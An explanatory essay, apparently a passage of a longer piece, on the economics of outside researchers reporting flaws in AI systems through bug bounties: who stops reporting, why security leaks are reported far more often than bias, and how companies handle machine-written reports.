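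Finally, a researcher can stop reporting. Two of the 24 hunters interviewed said they might keep a possible bug to themselves to avoid an argument about scope. People who have given up are much harder to find, and Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed those who had wanted to take part but couldn't.

### Who keeps looking, and for what

If the model is right, the people who keep reporting will mostly be those who can afford a loss. Some have a salary from elsewhere, and four of the hunters in the interviews said they kept a full-time job for stability. Others live where $5,000 buys more. About 40% of the hunters in the larger survey lived in South Asia, compared with 14% in North America. Automated senders will also keep reporting, since they spend so little on each report.

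Outside researchers have good reason to look for flaws that companies will pay to learn about. A researcher who finds a way to read other users' chats can expect nearly any programme that covers data leaks to accept the report. One who suspects that a chatbot treats job applicants differently by ethnicity has a much harder job. If the chatbot recommends 55% of one group and 50% of another, she needs about 1,600 test applications from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. She may then have nowhere to report it, because only about one AI company in twenty accepts such reports.

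Longpre and colleagues also heard from other researchers that people might avoid risky subjects, choosing milder attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images, because they were unsure how companies would react. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. This evidence comes from informal conversations almost three years ago among people who favoured a safe harbour. Nobody seems to have measured how outside researchers divide their time between security and harmful output.

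The Copyright Office, however, listed several studies in which academics had tested jailbreaks on systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard without apparent trouble. University researchers have salaries, and a paper about a biased chatbot can earn them credit even if the company never pays or replies. The skew is therefore probably much stronger in companies' inboxes than in research as a whole. A company that judged its product only by the reports it received would see many leaks and very little discrimination, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that its product rarely discriminates.

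### The case for answering less

Companies also learn about flaws from employees, who can see a model's training data and earlier versions, and from contractors, who can test it before release. A company that uses both well and runs its own automated attacks may lose little by ignoring a typical outside report. But ignoring outside reports may cause it to miss a problem it hadn't thought to look for, like OLMo's legal advice, and reports of such problems are hard to recognise from a subject line.

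Some researchers do well from reporting. Twelve of the 115 bounty hunters who gave their income made at least $75,000 a year from bounties, and the top rewards have risen since then. Some interviewees said they had no serious trouble with the people who handled their reports.

Higher rewards could make the problem worse. If the company in the invented example doubled its reward to $10,000, the careless sender with an AI tool would earn $100 an hour instead of $50, as would the careful researcher. Clearer scope helps the careful researcher much more than the careless sender, because she reads the rules before she starts.

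Some reports don't deserve a personal reply. Explaining to each careless sender why a machine-written report is wrong would take a company far longer than the sender spent on the report, and might encourage the sender to submit more. But an automatic notice that a report has been closed would take almost no effort, and the student with the calendar attack would then know that she could stop waiting and take her finding to CERT/CC.
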